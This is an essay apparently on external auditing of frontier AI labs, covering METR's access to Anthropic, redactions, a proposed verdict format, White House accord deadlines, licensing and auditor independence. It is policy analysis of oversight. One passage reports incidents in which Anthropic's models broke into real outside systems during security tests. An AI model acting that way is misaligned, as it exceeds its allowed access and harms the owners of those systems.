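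By then the terms had changed. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. It argued that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so evaluators would see the information and report reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

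The first large product of this closer access was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. It differs sharply from the October review:

| | October 20 review | November 5 assessment |
|---|---|---|
| What METR used | One internal report | Extensive internal data and about 15 staff interviews |
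| What Anthropic could remove | Any part, or the whole review | Any non-public information |
| What Anthropic did remove | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR saw far more in November than in October, so there was more that Anthropic wanted to protect. The heavy cuts in November, after none in October, are therefore a poor measure of how open Anthropic was. Anthropic said the cuts were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. Outsiders can't judge whether each cut was justified, but they know the cuts exist because METR had the right to disclose them and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

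METR says it took no payment from Anthropic for the November work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, which METR mostly used to analyse data. This is better than the old arrangement in Gujarat because METR had no fee to gain from a lenient verdict. But Anthropic still chose the evaluator and controlled its access.

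Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not independent, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks such ties would force an accountant to step aside. The concern about staffing is also reasonable, since Bot Mutiny reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on the November assessment, or roughly half a year's work for one person.

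METR's published record is evidence that it does not simply approve whatever Anthropic sends it. METR has called the company's evidence inadequate, reported an error in the company's survey summary and disclosed that the company removed most of the key evidence. An auditor in Gujarat who was eager to please would not have written any of that. But the false readings in Gujarat came to light only because someone else repeated the measurements, and no outsider can do that with METR's confidential evidence. Gyges is right that METR lacks a regulator's power, but that is a reason to add a regulator while keeping METR.

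Outside review can also help before the reviewer has written anything. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of security tests for incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems, and found three. While gathering records to share with METR in August, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then searched 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

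### What a verdict should state

A member of the public can't repeat METR's work, but she can check whether a verdict applies to her question and how much it depends on trust. She needs a few facts in one place to do that, and the table lists them for the October review.

| A verdict should state | METR's October review |
|---|---|
| The claim and its date | In July 2026, the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low |
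| What it doesn't cover | Later models, other kinds of catastrophe, and everyday failures such as wrong medical advice |
| What the auditor saw | Anthropic's internal risk report and nothing else |
| Who could change or block it | Anthropic, which removed nothing |
| The conclusion and the main reason | The claim is probably right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited |
| How confident the auditor is | This is a best guess, and the methods might not detect a higher risk |
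| When to stop relying on it | When Anthropic starts using a more capable model |

The last row follows from METR's reasoning and is not a date that METR set. The rest would fit into a short paragraph at the top of the review, for example:

> In July 2026, Anthropic's models probably posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own, mostly because their abilities were limited. We read one internal company report and ran no new tests. We are not confident that the methods would have revealed a higher risk. This verdict does not apply to newer models.

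METR already provides much of this information. It puts a statement about redactions at the top of its recent reviews, and its March 2026 review of an earlier report lists public and non-public evidence separately (METR, 2026). But a newcomer still has to know what "redaction" or "misalignment" means. METR could test the paragraph above by asking a few hundred people whether it covers the model Anthropic released in November. If many said yes, the paragraph would need rewriting.

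Stating confidence is harder. In the November assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR could give this range because it was estimating a rate. No comparable record of AI catastrophes exists from which to calculate a probability, so a precise percentage could look more scientific than it is. An auditor can still say what it would expect to see if the risk were higher, and whether it could have seen it.

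A verdict on a single company also gives readers nothing to compare it with. METR's pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), examined misalignment risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month. Studying several companies at once makes it easier to see whether a weakness is specific to one company or common across the industry.

### The White House deadlines

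SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are about to hire auditors under a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They signed it in September 2026 and promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.

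The accord originally had no dates. The White House published some on December 3, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, each company should hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should set minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

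The companies therefore hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and they set those standards themselves. In Gujarat, an auditor compared a factory's dust with a legal limit that also applied to its competitors. An AI auditor may find that a company has fully followed its own rules, but the public learns little from that if the rules are weak. A single standard for all six companies would make the verdicts easier to compare.

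Stan also points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract and receive no findings for a year.

### Licensing and independence

The White House is considering turning the accord into binding rules, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If it does, officials will have to decide who may act as an auditor. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would not require evaluators to be licensed, The Next Web reported in October 2026. Mowshowitz describes the draft as a variation on another bill, the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others.

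A licence could keep out firms that don't understand the technology. Gujarat's experience suggests it would not make the remaining firms honest, because auditors there already had certificates they could lose. Similarly, a 2002 American law put the auditors of company accounts under an oversight board that decides who can do the work, but companies went on choosing and paying their own auditors. When Duflo and colleagues published their study in 2013, they knew of no reform that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

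Strict licensing could also leave too few auditors. The experiment could draw on 42 audit firms in its first year, whereas Anthropic named only METR, SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators it was already working with. Choosing at random from so short a list would achieve little, especially if each group specialises in a different danger.

Most proposals on independence concern an auditor's ties to the company. Anthropic thinks evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) goes further and proposes a public register of conflicts of interest, limits on selling other services to the same client, and a waiting period for staff who move between auditors and developers. It also notes that many leading experts own shares in AI companies, so strict rules would exclude some of them.

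These measures are sensible, but a company could still choose a lenient auditor who owns none of its shares and has no friends on its staff. Gujarat's limits on repeat audits did not solve that problem either. A more direct remedy would be a central fund that the six companies pay into. A public body could choose their auditors and pay them from the fund, then assign auditors at random once there are enough qualified firms.

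Rechecks would need adapting because two honest experts may disagree about whether a catastrophic risk is "low", while two people measuring the same chimney can expect similar readings. Even restaurant inspectors in King County often disagreed about the same kitchen. A second evaluator could instead repeat a random sample of the factual work, such as test scores, counts of incidents and survey totals. This would catch mistakes like the miscounted answer that METR found in the spring. The companies would have to give the second evaluator the same access as the first, so the rechecks would work best if whoever runs the fund made them a condition in advance.

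### Will the public see the results?

None of the dated commitments in the accord is to publish the auditor's findings. A confidential audit can still be useful if it goes to someone who can act on it, as the audits in Gujarat did. The accord's timetable names only one such recipient, a committee of the company's own board.

Anthropic's terms with METR are better for outsiders, because METR publishes its conclusions and can disclose when the company has removed something. The same terms could apply to all six companies. A company could still remove trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, but it could not change the auditor's conclusion, the auditor's stated confidence or the notice that text is missing. If a company stopped an audit early, the auditor could say so.
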